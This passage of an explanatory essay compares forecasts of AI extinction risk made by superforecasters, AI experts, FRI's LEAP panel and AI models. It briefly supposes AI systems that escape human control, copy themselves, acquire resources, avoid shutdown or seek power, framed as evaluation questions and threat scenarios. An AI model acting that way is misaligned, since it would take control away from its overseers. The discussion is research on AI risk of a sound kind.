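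Alexander, with some discomfort, saw reasons to discount the tournament's forecasts. He thought that many participants had probably never met the arguments about extinction by AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too short to absorb them. Even the AI experts might have worked on things like robot arms rather than on AI risk. He had also already heard the superforecasters' arguments from others and found them poor. One compromise in the post is to act on the consensus but tell others one's own separate estimate, so that they don't count the same opinion twice.

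Some readers found this too convenient. One replied that a ten-year-old can follow the case for extinction by AI, so the participants had probably understood it and found it implausible. The reply has some force, because anyone can dismiss a panel by saying its members gave bad reasons. But understanding a scenario is easier than judging its likelihood, and some knowledge of how AI systems are built and trained could well help with that judgment.

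Readers also disagreed about whose expertise suits the question. One who sided with the experts argued that forecasters do well in geopolitics because similar past events supply a base rate, which is much harder to find for AI. Another, who sided with the superforecasters, answered that extinction by a hostile AI would involve a struggle between the AI and humanity, so forecasting it requires judging who would win, which is closer to the geopolitical questions on which superforecasters have a record than to the software that AI specialists know about.

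Not all good forecasters give low odds. A reader commenting on the announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) named the forecasting group Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. All three had done well in a contest that Alexander ran, and all rated AI risk higher than the average superforecaster did. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and hand-picked. FRI later found no correlation in the tournament between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

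Karger refuses to choose between the groups and also warns against averaging their forecasts, because the truth may not lie between 0.38% and 3%. Both estimates could be too high, because people may be bad at judging very small probabilities. If AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it, the experts' forecasts deserve more weight. Karger advises trying both figures in any calculation. The economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether the benefits of scientific progress outweigh its dangers, and the choice of forecast made a large difference to the results. When that happens, Karger says, people should be less sure of the conclusion.

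The Unjournal (2024), which publishes expert reviews of research, had reviewers evaluate FRI's report that summer. *Deep Analysis* lists their criticisms, which include the choice of experts, the lack of training for participants, possible bias from dropout and the display of earlier forecasts. The reviewers also objected that the confidence intervals didn't properly capture the uncertainty. FRI's interval for each median indicates how much the middle answer might vary if FRI recruited other people of the same kind. For extinction from any cause, the top of the superforecasters' interval was only about twice the bottom, but that narrow range doesn't measure how far all of them might be from the truth. According to *Deep Analysis*, the journal article kept these statistical methods.

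A more basic objection is that nobody can check such numbers. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) writes that Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions is to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. FRI carefully defined the event and set a deadline, but waiting does not help when the event is human extinction. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford also suspects that people often offer these numbers to start a conversation or attract attention.

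Tetlock is involved in one partial remedy, which is to forecast smaller AI disasters too, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can observe and count such events, and their frequency might be evidence about the larger risks. The inference is uncertain, because an AI that causes accidents and an AI that escapes human control could be very different problems.

Harford also objects that even an accurate forecast can be of little use. A mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. The forecast could have been exactly right and still have helped the company little. Karger answers this kind of complaint by saying that anyone who makes policy on AI already relies on some estimate of the danger, and that it is better to state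 the estimate so that others can argue with it. But he also wonders whether FRI was "focused on the wrong thing". Two people whose estimates differ tenfold might both want AI companies to be legally liable for the harm they cause, but FRI didn't ask participants about this in the tournament.

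## What later studies found about the disagreement

FRI held its smaller debate in April and May 2023, before it published the tournament's results, to find out why the two sides still disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes how FRI chose the participants. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, whom FRI expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of this group. Several had strong public records in short-run forecasting, so the debate was not simply between good forecasters and specialists.

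### Eight weeks of argument

The format addressed several of the complaints about the tournament. Participants discussed only AI, moderators stepped in when a thread turned hostile, and members of opposing camps had regular one-to-one calls. The sceptics first read Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays and other material on the dangers of AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

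The main question was how likely an existential catastrophe was by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups' final forecasts did not overlap, as the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the worried group was 2.4%.

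Little of the change in forecasts came from the debate itself. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned something like a new argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

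Scott Alexander had suspected that the tournament's participants never had time to absorb the case for AI risk. That explanation fits this study less well, because each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately. But FRI had picked these people because they disagreed strongly, so a random group might have changed its views more.

The difficulty of killing the last few survivors explains only part of the gap. When FRI asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The worried group's median was 32%.

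### What could change their minds by 2030

FRI asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

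That is very little, but high scores on this measure are hard to get. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two hypothetical forecasters who illustrate this. A worried participant starts at 25%, and would drop to 6.2% if some event with a 20% chance occurred, or rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic starts at 1%, and would rise to 3.37% or drop to 0.41%. If both have the same event in mind, the gap between them would shrink from 24 points to less than 3 if it occurred, and grow to more than 29 if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities of 20% and 80%, the two gaps average 24 points, the same as the initial gap.

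An event could therefore nearly end the argument and still have no expected effect on the gap. The expected gap changes in such a case only if the two people also disagree about how likely the event is. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point that if the two sides could expect a single question to remove much of their disagreement, they would already disagree less. So the 5% means that participants didn't expect the next few years to settle the matter, but it doesn't rule out an event that would.

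The METR question shows what kind of evidence each group wanted. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive, but said they would respond to a real demonstration of dangerous abilities. The worried participants would be somewhat reassured if years went by without one. Apart from this question, the groups' best questions had little in common. The worried group cared most about alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities made little difference to either group.

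### A dispute about pace

Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

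The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. Much of the dispute over 2100 therefore seems to be about how fast events will unfold. But FRI lengthened the period and added milder outcomes at the same time, so the results don't show how much each change narrowed the gap.

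The displacement dates have a similar weakness. A reader commenting on FRI's summary asked whether "displacement" would include people choosing to follow AI advisers that represented their interests well, and FRI's wording of the question allowed that reading. FRI also could not fully explain why the sceptics expected some 350 years between powerful AI and displacement. Some sceptics mentioned that AI might lack physical abilities and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans.

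Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to views that have little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are generalisations from history, and a good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't show which one fits a new kind of intelligence. The worried group was also more willing to trust an argument with many steps. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about 2030 was whether their own peers would have changed their minds by then.

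### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. (The total is higher than the 59 questions mentioned earlier, presumably because many of those covered several dates.) FRI scored the 38 in a September 2025 report and found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is well within what chance could produce.

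On AI, both groups had expected less than happened. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
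| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' median date had been 2035 and the experts' 2030.

Each of the four results was between two and four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who underestimated that improvement would probably miss all four. Together they are therefore closer in weight to a single result than to the product of the four ratios, about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would apply if the results were independent.

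It is also evidence about how fast AI improves, which bears only indirectly on whether AI will kill everyone. The debate had already suggested that progress in AI abilities would not change either side's views much. The tournament's two groups also remained far from agreement on extinction even when they assumed AGI by 2070. A superforecaster who admits to having been wrong about the speed of progress has a reason to raise their estimate of extinction risk, but not necessarily to the experts' level.

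The climate questions give another reason to interpret the AI results cautiously. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI results alone can't show whether the experts understood their field better or were just enthusiastic about a technology that happened to take off.

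FRI found no correlation across the tournament between forecasters' accuracy and their views on extinction by 2100, but the accuracy scores may have been too crude to reveal one. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A simple rule that assumes no change is hard to beat on such questions, and individual forecasters failed to beat it.

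These findings still give no special reason to trust the superforecasters on AI. The argument for trusting them was that good generalists can beat specialists on the specialists' own subject, but in the tournament they only matched the specialists overall and did worse on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result in contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the forecasting platform Hypermind underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margins. By the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

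More recent forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July.

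The specialists did better in Todd's comparison, but they also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like those of the Millennium Prize was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd's comparison is informal and partly a review of Todd's own forecasts, but it agrees with the earlier results.

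### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether they change their minds, which a single tournament cannot. It is also much larger than the tournament. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

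The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups mostly expected similar progress in the panel's early surveys. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on some of the main questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports a median date for AGI of 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. In the tournament, their date for advanced AI had been 14 years later than the experts'.

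The 2026 definition of AGI was demanding. AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel had to agree that it existed. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. A median date of 2050 under that assumption therefore means only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. On the experts' figures, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

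The definition of AGI had changed since 2022, so the two sets of AGI dates don't show how far anyone's views moved. A better measure is a question that FRI asked the same people twice, about nine months apart. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

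### Catastrophe forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, their median forecast was 2%. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, it was 10%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe to AI under rapid progress, and roughly 30% under slow progress.

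Participants who gave high odds and those who gave low odds agreed that speed matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about a smaller disaster. FRI asked about an event driven by AI that would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70%, the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. Both superforecasters and experts thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes. A single accident could meet this threshold, while a catastrophe would need more than 800 million deaths, so someone can consider the first likely and the second remote. FRI's summary of the survey gives catastrophe medians only for the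 experts, so it doesn't show whether the 2022 gap between the two groups has closed.

In September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading AI models. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, along with the LEAP experts' median forecasts without any assumption about progress. The table compares both sets of forecasts with the tournament's.

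| Catastrophe caused by AI, by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' figure for 2100 fell from 12% to 5% between 2022 and 2026, but the two figures come from different groups of experts. FRI had found the tournament's experts largely through organisations concerned with existential risk, whereas more than half of the experts in LEAP's second survey were economists or think-tank staff. This difference could explain the whole drop, even if no expert became less worried.

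The 10% under rapid progress looks closer to the old 12%, but the tournament's participants didn't have to assume rapid progress. It is also hard to tell how likely the LEAP experts thought rapid progress was. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave it a 23% chance by 2030, but FRI had asked what share of the panel would choose that description at the end of 2030. An expert certain that 23% of the panel would choose it would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would.

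The AI models' 12.3% is almost the same as the 2022 experts' figure, but it isn't independent support for it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web before it forecasts, and published estimates of AI risk are easy to find there. The models' forecasts also varied, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

AI forecasters have a strong short-run record. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least equal to the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far that success carries over to other kinds of questions. In 2022, it was likewise unclear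 how far the superforecasters' short-run success carried over.
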